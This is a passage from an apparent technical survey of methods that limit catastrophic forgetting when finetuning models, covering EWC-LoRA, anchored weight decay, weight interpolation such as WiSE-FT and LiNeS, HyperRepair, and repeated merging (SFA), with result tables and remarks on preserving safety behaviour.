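The uniform penalty improved retention but made new learning worse, so final accuracy stayed the same. EWC-LoRA retained more and reduced new-task performance by less than one point. This supports importance weighting, although the comparison includes only one result for the uniform penalty rather than a full trade-off curve.

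The Fisher computed before the first task may have performed poorly because Zheng and colleagues computed it from the data of all ten tasks the network was about to learn. The penalty therefore held back weights that those tasks may have needed to change. Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that frozen weights add noise to the estimate, but their proof shows that the gradient for the full weights is identical to the gradient for the low-rank change, so the timing and the choice of data are more likely causes. Fisher values computed from older abilities, as in *Language Models Meet World Models*, could work much better.

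EWC-LoRA lowered new-task performance more on some other image collections. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of familiar objects, it raised retention from 78.6% to 95.6% but lowered new-task performance from 99.6% to 93.2%. Zheng and colleagues used λ = 10⁷ throughout, with Fisher values computed from true labels. With the exact Fisher, the best λ on the small photographs was 10⁵, which is another reason not to copy λ between implementations.

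When the Fisher values for old tasks were recomputed as training continued, their sizes changed, but the ranking of the weights by importance remained fairly stable over sequences of 10 and 20 tasks. The running total of Fisher values therefore seems to keep much of its useful information, even though the individual values go out of date.

### EWC on sequences of language tasks

Zheng and colleagues also tested EWC-LoRA on language models that learned four text-classification tasks in three orders. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's weight changes orthogonal to those from earlier tasks. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EWC-LoRA reached 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA and 60.3% for TreeLoRA, another LoRA method.

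These results show that EWC-LoRA can compete with other LoRA methods on language tasks. But the comparison doesn't include plain LoRA or separate scores for retention and new-task performance, so we can't tell how much the penalty reduced forgetting or limited new learning.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) evaluates EWC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with λ set to 100 using validation data. On a retention score where values near 1 mean the model keeps almost everything it has learned, EWC reached 0.973, compared with 0.92 for unprotected finetuning. But the model learned new tasks less well with EWC than with any other method in the comparison, and EWC's overall performance score was only 0.008 higher than that of unprotected finetuning.

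The paper's own method penalizes changes in the model's internal features, which it identifies with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's activity into simpler parts. A version that also used replay matched EWC's retention and learned new tasks at least as well as unprotected finetuning. Llama forgot little even without protection, so no method could improve its retention much. Gemma retained far less without protection, at 0.69.

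Varying the penalty by layer might make it interfere less with new learning. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025) combines an importance value for each weight with a coefficient for each layer, so that some layers can serve mainly the new task and others mainly general knowledge. It reports state-of-the-art results with GPT-J and LLaMA-3 on scientific, physical and medical tasks.

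### Anchored weight decay for evolution strategies

Evolution strategies finetune a model without computing gradients. In each iteration, the method makes N copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each copy and scores the copies on the new task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise in the copies that scored above average:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + (η/N) Σ_n r_n ε_n

Here η is the learning rate, ε_n is the noise in copy n, and r_n is that copy's score relative to the others.

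*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Models trained with either method learned Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, about equally well, but evolution strategies gradually damaged an earlier skill. The paper attributes this damage to weight changes about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's.

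Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the forgetting mainly to a random walk. If a weight has no effect on the score, its updates are pure noise, with a variance of about η²/N per iteration. For a model with d such weights, the expected squared distance from the starting point after T iterations is

η²Td / N

Increasing the number of copies from 30 to 128 should therefore divide the distance by about 2.1, the square root of 128/30. In the experiments, the distance fell by about half.

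Their remedy, anchored weight decay (AWD), adds a second step after each update:

θ_t ← θ_t − ηλ(θ_t − θ_0)

In this L2 version, the second step is the same slight merge as in gradient descent with an L2 penalty, with the base model θ_0 as the anchor. Under the same simple model, the squared distance levels off at roughly the value an unanchored run reaches after 1/(2ηλ) iterations. Weights that matter for the new task can still move because their updates consistently point in the same direction.

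AWD treats all weights equally. Schweighofer and colleagues argue that people may use a language model for so many tasks that no single set of importance values is available. They also tested an L1 version, which pulls each weight back by a fixed amount and resets very small changes to zero.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on 200 Countdown problems and tested on six other tasks, including maths, logic and common sense. The table gives changes in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

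| Method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies, no anchor | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 30 copies, L2 anchor (λ = 10) | +43.8 | −1.0 |
| 30 copies, L1 anchor (λ = 0.01) | +44.3 | −0.9 |
| 128 copies, no anchor | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies, no anchor | +48.4 | +0.3 |

Each anchor reduced forgetting by about four points but left the Countdown score 1.0 to 1.5 points lower. The benefit is uncertain because the average fall without an anchor had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across the three runs. AWD gave most of the retention benefit of a larger population of 128 copies with less than a quarter of the model evaluations per iteration, but the larger population performed clearly better on the new task.

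Schweighofer and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ and reducing it until the model does as well on the new task as it would without an anchor. This procedure doesn't need old-task data. In their sweep, very small values of λ hardly reduced forgetting and very large values prevented learning, but there was a useful range in between.

### Forgetting as recoverable drift

Schweighofer and colleagues also argue that much of the apparent forgetting under evolution strategies is temporary. During training on Countdown, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, fell by 8 points over the first 300 iterations. It returned to its original level by the end of training, although the model had not trained on HellaSwag.

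The recovery suggests that the model still had the underlying ability when its score was low. But recovery was unreliable across three runs. Without an anchor, HellaSwag accuracy at the end of training averaged 8.2 points below its starting level, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Developers who have no tests for the old tasks wouldn't know when to stop training, and continuing could make performance worse again.

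Forgetting occurred with GRPO as well as with evolution strategies. When Schweighofer and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on ProofWriter, a logic task, the model lost considerable accuracy on GSM8K. Across their wider set of experiments, the median change on earlier tasks was −2.5 points for evolution strategies and +0.3 for GRPO.

### Weight distance and KL divergence as predictors

Evolution strategies can move a model's weights a long way without causing much forgetting. Even with AWD, they moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO did, but the KL divergence from the base model on earlier tasks was about the same. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that evolution strategies moved four models about 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The paper suggests that part of this distance comes from random movement in directions that barely affect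 the reward.

*RL's Razor* compared several predictors of forgetting in a small network. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, and was then trained further on only the digits. For each predictor, the researchers fitted a curve relating it to the loss of accuracy on clothing and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

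| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

The spectral norm measures the largest effect that a change in a weight matrix can have on an input of fixed size. The Fisher-weighted change is closest to EWC's penalty, which is meant to approximate the KL divergence on the old task. Its weaker result suggests that the weights moved too far for the approximation to hold or that interactions between weights mattered.

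*RL's Razor* reports that KL divergence predicts forgetting in language models with an R² of 0.71, but it gives no corresponding figures for weight change, so the direct comparison between predictors comes only from the small network. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.27 for a straight-line fit.

Experiments on the small network also provided evidence that reducing KL divergence can reduce forgetting. Several ways of labeling the digits satisfied the odd-or-even task, so the researchers could choose the labels that kept the network's predictions closest to the base model's. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had previously been the better method.

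The Countdown experiments contradict the claim that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts forgetting. GRPO had a much higher KL divergence on Countdown than any version of evolution strategies but forgot less than the unanchored version with 30 copies. KL divergence on the earlier tasks was more informative, and it was highest for the unanchored 30-copy version. Random drift can change a model's answers on old tasks while barely changing its answers on the new one, so measurements on the new task alone can miss the drift.

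AWD's results fit the earlier finding that staying closer to the anchor helps within one training recipe. There is also evidence that the direction in which the weights move matters. Wang and colleagues finetuned a model separately on eight tasks, using either LoRA or a method that changes the strengths of existing patterns in each weight matrix but not their directions. The second method preserved GSM8K performance much more consistently than LoRA, but it learned the eight tasks less well.

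Among output-based methods, *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) gives the model a target output distribution that moves gradually during finetuning. This bounds each local change in the model's predictions, while a standard KL penalty measures the total change from a fixed reference model.

### Weight penalties and safety behavior

Finetuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. A direct test of whether a weight penalty prevents this would finetune a safe model with and without the penalty, then compare how often each version gives harmful answers when both perform equally well on the new task. Schweighofer and colleagues leave whether AWD preserves safety behavior to future work.

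In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used AWD to restore safety after reasoning training. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using evolution strategies and only 30 prompts. The penalty anchored the model to the original VibeThinker-3B to preserve its reasoning while its safety behavior changed.

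The model gave fewer unsafe responses after this training and largely kept its accuracy on a set of maths problems. However, a single AI model judged the responses during both training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could reflect that judge's preferences. Latif and colleagues say they have not yet established whether the improvement holds with an independent judge.

To protect safety during reasoning training, developers would instead anchor to the safe model they started with. EWC could have a particular weakness here, because a model that refuses with high confidence may have the near-zero Fisher values that Liu and Chang found in confident image classifiers. Experiments would need to test whether this matters for refusals.

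A weight penalty also can't address differences in safety that arise without any change in the weights. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% for the model with 1.7 billion weights, and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the one with 8 billion, though the second increase could be due to chance. A penalty can at best preserve the anchor's safety in each mode, so developers need to test the anchor in the mode people will use with the finetuned model.

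## Experiments that merge once, after finetuning

Like Fisher-weighted merging, plain interpolation lets developers choose the anchor's influence after training. They can finetune once without an anchor and then merge at any number of α values, whereas a penalty requires a new run for each value of λ. Each merge takes one pass over the weights, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either original.

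Testing the merged models still takes time and held-out data. With data for both the new task and the abilities they want to keep, developers can plot the whole trade-off curve and pick a point on it. With only new-task data, they can decide how much new-task performance to give up and use the smallest α that stays within that limit. Both approaches assume that the models between the two endpoints perform well, which is usually true for a model and its base but not for some heavily trained releases.

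### WiSE-FT

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) named this procedure WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* and tested it on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify images without finetuning by choosing which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", best fits an image. Finetuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but less accurate on unusual pictures of the same objects.

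They measured this loss on five other test sets. One contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's process, and the others contain artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older network had misclassified. The table shows accuracy as α increases from the original CLIP to the finetuned model. The rows for 0.4 and 0.75 come from an earlier version of the paper by Wortsman and colleagues, which has the same two endpoints.

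| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.4 | 86.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (finetuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

An equal merge is more accurate than both endpoints on both measures. Sending each image to one of the two models at random would give the average of their accuracies, 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted tests. The equal merge beats this average by more than five points on each. At α = 0.4, the merged model matches the finetuned model on ImageNet and is 8.7 points better on the shifted tests.

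The merge also improved accuracy on the new task for all seven image datasets that Wortsman and colleagues finetuned on, as it did in Hao and colleagues' experiments on overadaptation. At α = 0.5, the gains ranged from 0.6 points on ImageNet to 2.8 on a texture dataset. On six further tests with shifted data, including satellite images and video frames, the merged model scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the finetuned model, and it scored at most 0.3 points lower on the original versions of those tasks.

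The case where finetuning changes only the last layer helps explain these gains. Merging the weights then averages the scores that the two models give each class. Suppose the original CLIP scores a sketch of a lemon 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the finetuned model scores it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the merged model correctly answers "lemon" because the original was more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the finetuned model on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it was more accurate.

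When finetuning changes only the last layer, merging is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Merging at α = 0.5 in this case gave 83.7% on ImageNet, 1.5 points below the same model before merging, and 75.9% on the shifted tests. When finetuning changes every layer, merging is no longer the same as averaging scores, and the results are better.

Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, and also tried an L2 penalty towards the original weights. None of these produced a better trade-off curve than the best merges. The only method that reached the same curve also averaged weights, by keeping a running average during training. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other differed by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests, so developers who look only at ImageNet can't tell which setting is safer.

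They recommend α = 0.5 when developers know nothing about the data the model will be used on. The best α for each test gave slightly higher accuracy, 87.1% on ImageNet and an average of 77.4% on the shifted tests, but they chose those values using the test results, so the accuracy at α = 0.5 is the fairer estimate of what a developer could expect.

These experiments test only part of what people usually mean by forgetting. In the shifted tests, the model has to recognize the same objects as in ImageNet, so the original and finetuned models can both do the task before the merge. Retaining an unrelated ability is harder, and later experiments tested it.

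### Merging and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, usually with a reward model that predicts those preferences. The model's loss of other abilities during this training is called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether merging could reduce it.

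The anchor was OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, after it had been finetuned to follow instructions. Ten further rounds of training aimed to make the model helpful and harmless. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the losses:

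- stopping the training after two, four, six or eight rounds
- L1 and L2 penalties towards the anchor, at five strengths each
- LoRA at several ranks
- distillation from the anchor at three strengths
- a moving average of the weights
- interpolation with the anchor at different values of α.

Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Interpolation gave a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others, which agrees with the CLIP result. The experiment therefore favors merging over the uniform penalties tested, although the L2 strengths covered only a factor of ten. It did not include EWC, so it doesn't show how merging compares with a penalty based on importance.

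Lin and colleagues also compared interpolation with a KL penalty applied during training with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. Interpolation did better than all three penalty strengths they tested, but they couldn't test weaker penalties properly because training collapsed.

The other comparison was with rehearsal, which was possible because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. The rehearsal runs mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Rehearsal beat interpolation on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation, despite using much more training compute. The rehearsed text came to at most about 1.6 billion tokens, a little over 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. A random sample that small may contain little text relevant to a particular ability, so rehearsal could do better with data chosen for the abilities developers want to keep.

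Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without lowering alignment performance. In their formula, α is the share of the model after RLHF, so the recommended merge would keep only a fifth of the change from RLHF. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that interpolation trades reward for retention. The 0.2 may instead be the anchor's share. Sweeping α takes little compute, so developers have little reason to copy the recommended value.

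### Merging some layers more than others

A single α keeps the same fraction of the finetuning change in every layer. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and merged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Merging only the earliest layers raised the reward and the scores on other tasks. Merging the middle or late layers gave different trade-offs.

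Their explanation is that different tasks share many basic features, such as representations of words, and that the two models learn partly different sets of them. They illustrate this with a simple classifier. Suppose each model uses n features, the two models have m of those features in common, and each feature fails with probability p. For two similar tasks, accuracy increases with the following quantities:

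single model: (1 − p) × √n

merged model: (1 − p) × √2 × n / √(n + m)

If the two models use exactly the same features, m equals n and merging gains nothing. If they have no features in common, the merged model's value is √2 times as high, or about 41% higher. With half their features in common, it is about 15% higher. The merged model has a wider range of features, so it depends less on any one of them.

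In this model, merging leaves accuracy on both tasks unchanged when the tasks have nothing in common. The theory can therefore explain why merging some layers improves performance on both tasks, but not why merging a whole network usually lowers the reward. That loss requires conflicts between the two sets of weights, and the simple classifier doesn't include them.

Lin and colleagues used these results to design heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each of the three blocks its own mixing weight. HMA fixes the average of the three weights and searches for the combination that makes the model most likely to produce a set of high-reward answers. The search needs no data from the old tasks. HMA gave a better trade-off than a single α. Dividing the network into six or nine blocks instead of three worked slightly less well, probably because the extra mixing weights overfitted the reward.

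They also applied HMA to two released models with about 7 billion weights, Zephyr-7B-β, which is based on Mistral-7B, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate in the table is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to the answers of a GPT-4 reference model.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After HMA | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
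| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After HMA | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores improved, though most of the gains are small and come without margins of error. The table has no result for a plain merge, so it doesn't show how much the separate mixing weights contributed. In another test with a different automatic judge, HMA did better than a plain merge on the Mistral-based model.

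Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, replaced the search with a fixed rule. The method keeps a larger share of the finetuning change in each successive layer. For layer l of L, the mixing weight is

α_l = γ + (1 − γ) × (l − 1) / (L − 1)

With 12 layers and γ = 0.2, the first layer keeps 20% of its change, the sixth keeps 56% and the last keeps all of it. The rule assumes that early layers hold general features and late layers hold most of what is specific to the new task.

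To test this, they finetuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks, then evaluated each finetuned model on its own task and the other seven. The tasks include recognizing car models, road signs, handwritten digits and satellite images, so this is closer to a test of unrelated abilities than the ImageNet experiments were.

| Model | Finetuned task | Other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.3% | 48.3% |
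| Finetuned | 90.5% | 38.0% |
| Finetuned, then LiNeS | 90.3% | 48.0% |

LiNeS recovered 10.0 of the 10.3 points of accuracy lost on the other tasks and lowered accuracy on the new one by 0.2 points. Reversing the rule, so that the late layers moved back towards the anchor instead, gave worse results on both measures. On a larger set of 20 tasks, the models kept an average of 99.8% of their finetuned accuracy on the new task and 97.9% of the original CLIP's accuracy on the others.

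Wang and colleagues chose γ for each model by balancing its accuracy on the finetuned task against its accuracy on the others, so reproducing the result requires test data for the abilities developers want to protect. The baseline for this result was also a model with no merging at all. They compared LiNeS directly with a single α using 70 CLIP models finetuned on ImageNet. On average, applying LiNeS before interpolating gave a better trade-off curve on all five shifted tests used for WiSE-FT.

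The evidence is mixed on which layers should stay closest to the base model. Lubana and colleagues cited earlier work in which changes to late layers caused most of the forgetting. Some of Lin and colleagues' trial merges beat a single α by keeping less of the RLHF change in the later layers, which is the reverse of the LiNeS rule. The best pattern probably depends on the network and the task, so developers should compare LiNeS with a single α before using it.

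### A clinical model that had lost its instructions

Developers often want a model that has specialized knowledge and also follows instructions, like the animal-sound model in Crisostomi's thesis. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a model for medicine in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*. They continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, clinical guidelines and hospital notes. They then merged the result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base.

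This differs from the usual merge with an anchor because neither model was derived from the other. The instruction-tuned model had not been trained on the hospital notes, and the clinical model had not been through Meta's instruction training. The merge therefore gave the clinical model a new ability rather than restoring a lost one, although Lyu and colleagues describe the problem as forgetting.

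They merged the two models at intervals of one tenth, along both a straight line and an arc between them. The arc method, spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), is meant to preserve the overall size of the weights. The table compares the original models with two of the SLERP merges. Medical scores are averages over several question-answering tests. IFEval, the instruction-following test, checks whether answers meet explicit requirements.

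| Share of instruction-tuned model | Medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clinical model) | 69.0% | 22.4% |
| 40% | 70.4% | not given |
| 70% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| 100% | 68.5% | 52.5% |

The 70% merge scored 29 points higher than the clinical model on instruction following and lost nothing on medical questions. It came within a point of the instruction-tuned model. Making nine merged models took 40 minutes, not counting the tests, while finetuning the clinical model on 409,593 medical instructions took more than 18 hours on the same hardware.

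The medical scores are weak evidence of how much merging hurts performance on the new task, because the two original models differed by only half a point. Even if merging had discarded everything the clinical model learned from its 282 billion tokens, the medical score would barely have fallen. A test of knowledge that only the clinical model had would be more informative.

Part of the gain at 40% may also be luck, because Lyu and colleagues tried 18 merges and picked the best using the same benchmarks they report. However, the medical scores rose fairly smoothly towards a peak in the middle of the range, which random variation alone would be unlikely to produce.

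As a more practical test, Lyu and colleagues finetuned each model on five writing tasks, such as summarizing a hospital stay or an X-ray report. They scored each model's text before and after this finetuning by its similarity to reference answers. Before it, the SLERP merge scored highest on four tasks. On the fifth, hospital-stay summaries, it scored slightly below the clinical model that had been finetuned on medical instructions. After it, the merge scored highest on all five. With 64 training examples of X-ray summaries, the merge scored 0.517, about the same as the clinical model with 256. A merge can therefore be a good starting point for further finetuning as well as a finished model.

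The straight-line merge did less well than the SLERP merge. After finetuning, it beat the clinical model on two of the five tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The shape of the path probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two paths are almost the same unless continued pretraining had turned the weights by much more than, say, 10°. At that angle, an equal SLERP merge multiplies each weight vector by 0.502, compared with 0.5 on the straight line. The merges also used different shares of the instruction-tuned model, 40% for SLERP and 50% for the straight line, and the results don't include repeated runs. The difference between the two merges' scores gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the merging method.

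### HyperRepair and corrections that depend on the prompt

A merged model uses the same mix of base and finetuned weights for every input. A model finetuned to classify contracts, for example, might need its finetuned weights for contracts and its original abilities for everything else. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the finetuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model only when needed.

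The side network has about 10 million weights, roughly 0.13% as many as the main model. It reads the model's internal states and computes a correction to the final one, just before the model predicts its next word:

repaired state = finetuned state + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the side network calculates from the prompt. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for prompts from the finetuned domain. At 0, the model behaves exactly as it did before the repair.

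Training a side network for every finetuned model would be slow, so Tang and colleagues trained a second network to generate the side networks' weights. They ran 150 general prompts through each finetuned model and recorded how its internal states differed from those of the base model. The second network learned from nine finetuned models to turn this record into a suitable side network. It could then generate one for a new model in less than a minute, without data from that model's domain.

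The experiments used models finetuned with LoRA in three domains that the second network had not been trained on: contract classification, requests to a digital assistant, and reading comprehension that involves arithmetic. The table shows average scores across 15 general benchmarks. The best alternative for Qwen prunes harmful finetuning changes, and the best alternative for Llama sets up LoRA to protect existing knowledge.

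| Model | Base | Finetuned | Best alternative | HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 51.2 |

Tang and colleagues report that the repaired models retained 99.5% of their finetuned performance in the new domains and reached 93.4% of the base models' general scores, up from about 82% before the repair. HyperRepair recovered about three quarters of the general performance lost in finetuning for Qwen and half for Llama.

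Some of this improvement is new learning. Tang and colleagues trained the side networks on labeled examples from the same 15 benchmarks, or on similar programming problems where a benchmark had no training set. After repair, the Qwen model finetuned on reading comprehension averaged 66.7, above the base model's 63.3. A method that only restored lost abilities probably wouldn't exceed the base by that much. The repair works on unseen domains, but these results don't show whether it would restore an ability missing from its training data.

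The main comparison also leaves out plain interpolation, so it can't show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. All the finetuned models used the same training recipe, with a fairly high learning rate of 0.0003. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that gentler finetuning might have left less damage to repair.

The gate seems to matter. When Tang and colleagues kept the correction on for every prompt, general scores rose but performance in the finetuned domain fell. In a merge, α controls the same trade-off. The gate reduces the trade-off by adjusting the correction for each prompt, but the side network has to run for every word the model generates.

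### Merging to protect safety behavior

Whether a merge helps or harms safety depends on which model had the safety training. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, RLHF taught the model to be helpful and harmless, and the anchor was the model before RLHF. Merging towards the anchor restored translation and reading skills but lost some of the reward. A developer who uses this method to reduce the alignment tax could therefore also weaken refusals.

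To protect safety during later finetuning, developers would anchor to the safe model, as they would with a weight penalty. WiSE-FT compares merging with choosing randomly between the two models, which gives a useful minimum standard for the share of harmful requests that the merged model answers. Suppose the safe model answers 2% of harmful requests and the finetuned model answers 30%. Sending a random half of requests to each model would give 16% on average. A merge that answers 16% and scores halfway between the two models on the new task does no better than random choice on either measure.

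The reward in Lin and colleagues' experiment doesn't provide this measurement because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. A model could keep a high reward by becoming more helpful while refusing fewer harmful requests. The win rates for the Zephyr models measure how much a judge likes the answers to ordinary instructions. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval have a similar gap, since a model can meet every formatting requirement in a dangerous answer. Lyu and colleagues leave factual accuracy, invented content and clinical safety to a future review by clinicians.

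Developers could also tune a merge too closely to one safety test. Lin and colleagues used AdaMerging, which learns a separate mixing weight for each layer, to optimize a merge for reading comprehension. The merged model did poorly on common-sense questions. A merge tuned to refuse the requests in one test might similarly fail to refuse other kinds of harmful requests, or the same requests in another language or spread over a long conversation. Developers need to keep some safety tests out of the search for α and run them only on the model they have chosen.

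A gated repair would also need to be tested on harmful requests written as routine questions from the finetuned domain. HyperRepair's gate turns the correction off when a prompt looks like part of that domain, so if developers used a similar side network to restore refusals, the correction might stay off for these requests. An ordinary merge doesn't have this weakness because its weights are the same for every prompt.

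## Experiments that merge repeatedly during a sequence of tasks

A single merge after finetuning has to undo all the damage at once. If developers instead merge several times during finetuning, training continues from the merged weights each time and can relearn some of what the merge removed. This gives training more opportunities to reach weights that suit the new task and stay close to the anchor.

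### Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging

Kleiman and colleagues call their version Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA). Over T steps of training on the new task, SFA merges the current weights with the previous task's checkpoint every pT steps and again at the end. The default mixing weight is α = 0.5.

The merging frequency p is the fraction of the run between merges, so a smaller p means more merges. At p = 0.25 there are four, one after each quarter of the run. At p = 1 the only merge comes at the end, which is the same procedure as WiSE-FT.

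The main experiments finetuned three language models on maths and then on law. In the table, the maths score is the share of GSM8K problems solved, and the law score is accuracy on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings.

| Training on law | Llama 2 7B: law | Llama 2 7B: maths | Pythia 2.8B: law | Pythia 2.8B: maths | Qwen2.5 1.5B: law | Qwen2.5 1.5B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
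| None yet (maths model) | 21% | 42% | 19% | 38% | 26% | 60% |
| No anchor | 64% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| SFA, p = 1 | 61% | 0.2% | 74% | 5% | 81% | 1% |
| SFA, p = 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 69% | 13% | 77% | 12% |
| SFA, p = 0.25 | 53% | 46% | 67% | 31% | 79% | 35% |
| Rehearsal, 10% maths data | 46% | 49% | 72% | 33% | 79% | 51% |
| Joint training | 86% | 54% | 76% | 40% | 83% | 59% |

A single equal-weight merge at the end preserved almost none of the maths performance, while four merges preserved more than half of it in every model. With four merges, Llama's maths score ended slightly higher than it was before the law training.

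Kleiman and colleagues describe the loss on the new task as minimal, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama or Pythia. With four merges, Qwen did as well on CaseHOLD as it did without an anchor. Llama scored 11 points lower, about a quarter of what it had gained from unanchored training, and Pythia scored 9 points lower.

Llama's result looks much worse on another law test, which involves judging whether clauses in online terms of service are unfair. Its accuracy fell from 86% without an anchor to 13% at p = 0.25. However, the original Llama also scored 13%, and many of the Pythia models scored exactly 87%. Since these scores add up to 100%, about 87% of the clauses probably have the same label, and a model that always gives one answer will score either 13% or 87%. The unanchored Llama may have learned little more than which answer is more common. Four merges lowered Qwen's score only from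 92% to 89%, so it stayed above 87%.

A single merge with a smaller α doesn't give the same result as repeated merging. When one final merge kept 25% of Pythia's law training, the model scored 42% on law and 27% on maths, worse on both than with four equal merges. For Llama, the same single merge gave 55% on law but only 10% on maths. These results fit the earlier one-weight model, in which frequent merging mainly limits changes to weights that the new task changes slowly. In that model, though, a shorter run with one merge gave much the same benefit, and the experiments don't include that comparison.

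### When one merge does as well

Repeated merging had no clear advantage when the tasks were maths and code. The table shows Pythia's results after it learned maths and then code. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so 4% is about six of them.

| Training on code | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (maths model) | 0% | 38% |
| No anchor | 13% | 1% |
| One merge, α = 0.7 | 11% | 22% |
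| One merge, α = 0.5 | 6% | 33% |
| One merge, α = 0.4 | 4% | 34% |
| SFA, p = 0.25 | 4% | 35% |

Four equal merges gave almost the same result as one merge at α = 0.4. Both kept nearly all of the maths score but lost more than two thirds of the programming score, a loss too large to call minimal. Before any finetuning, Pythia solved 7% of the programming problems, so the anchored model was worse at code than the base model, even after training on code.

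Llama was trained on the two subjects in the opposite order, with a similar outcome. Merging four times, rather than once at the end, raised its HumanEval score from 18% to 22% but lowered its GSM8K score from 49% to 36%.

Kleiman and colleagues suggest that early merging helps most with tasks that a model learns quickly. The law tests are multiple choice, and a model may learn to answer them in a quarter of a run, while learning to write programs probably takes longer. Developers can't assume that p = 0.25 will suit a new task. They can first try one final merge at several values of α as a comparison, which takes little compute.

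### Comparison with rehearsal

Kleiman and colleagues regard SFA at p = 0.25 as comparable to rehearsal on maths and law. With Llama, the two were about even, since SFA scored 7 points higher on law and 3 lower on maths. With Pythia, rehearsal was slightly better on both. The gap was clearest with Qwen, which solved 35% of the maths problems with SFA, 41% with 5% rehearsal and 51% with 10% rehearsal, all at nearly the same law score. Rehearsal was somewhat better overall, but SFA needed no old data.

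SFA kept Pythia's weights close to its maths checkpoint, at a distance of 11 with p = 0.10, compared with 91 without an anchor. With 10% rehearsal instead, the distance was 82, yet the model still solved 33% of the problems. Rehearsing old examples evidently moves a model towards distant weights that suit both tasks, while SFA can only limit how far the weights move.

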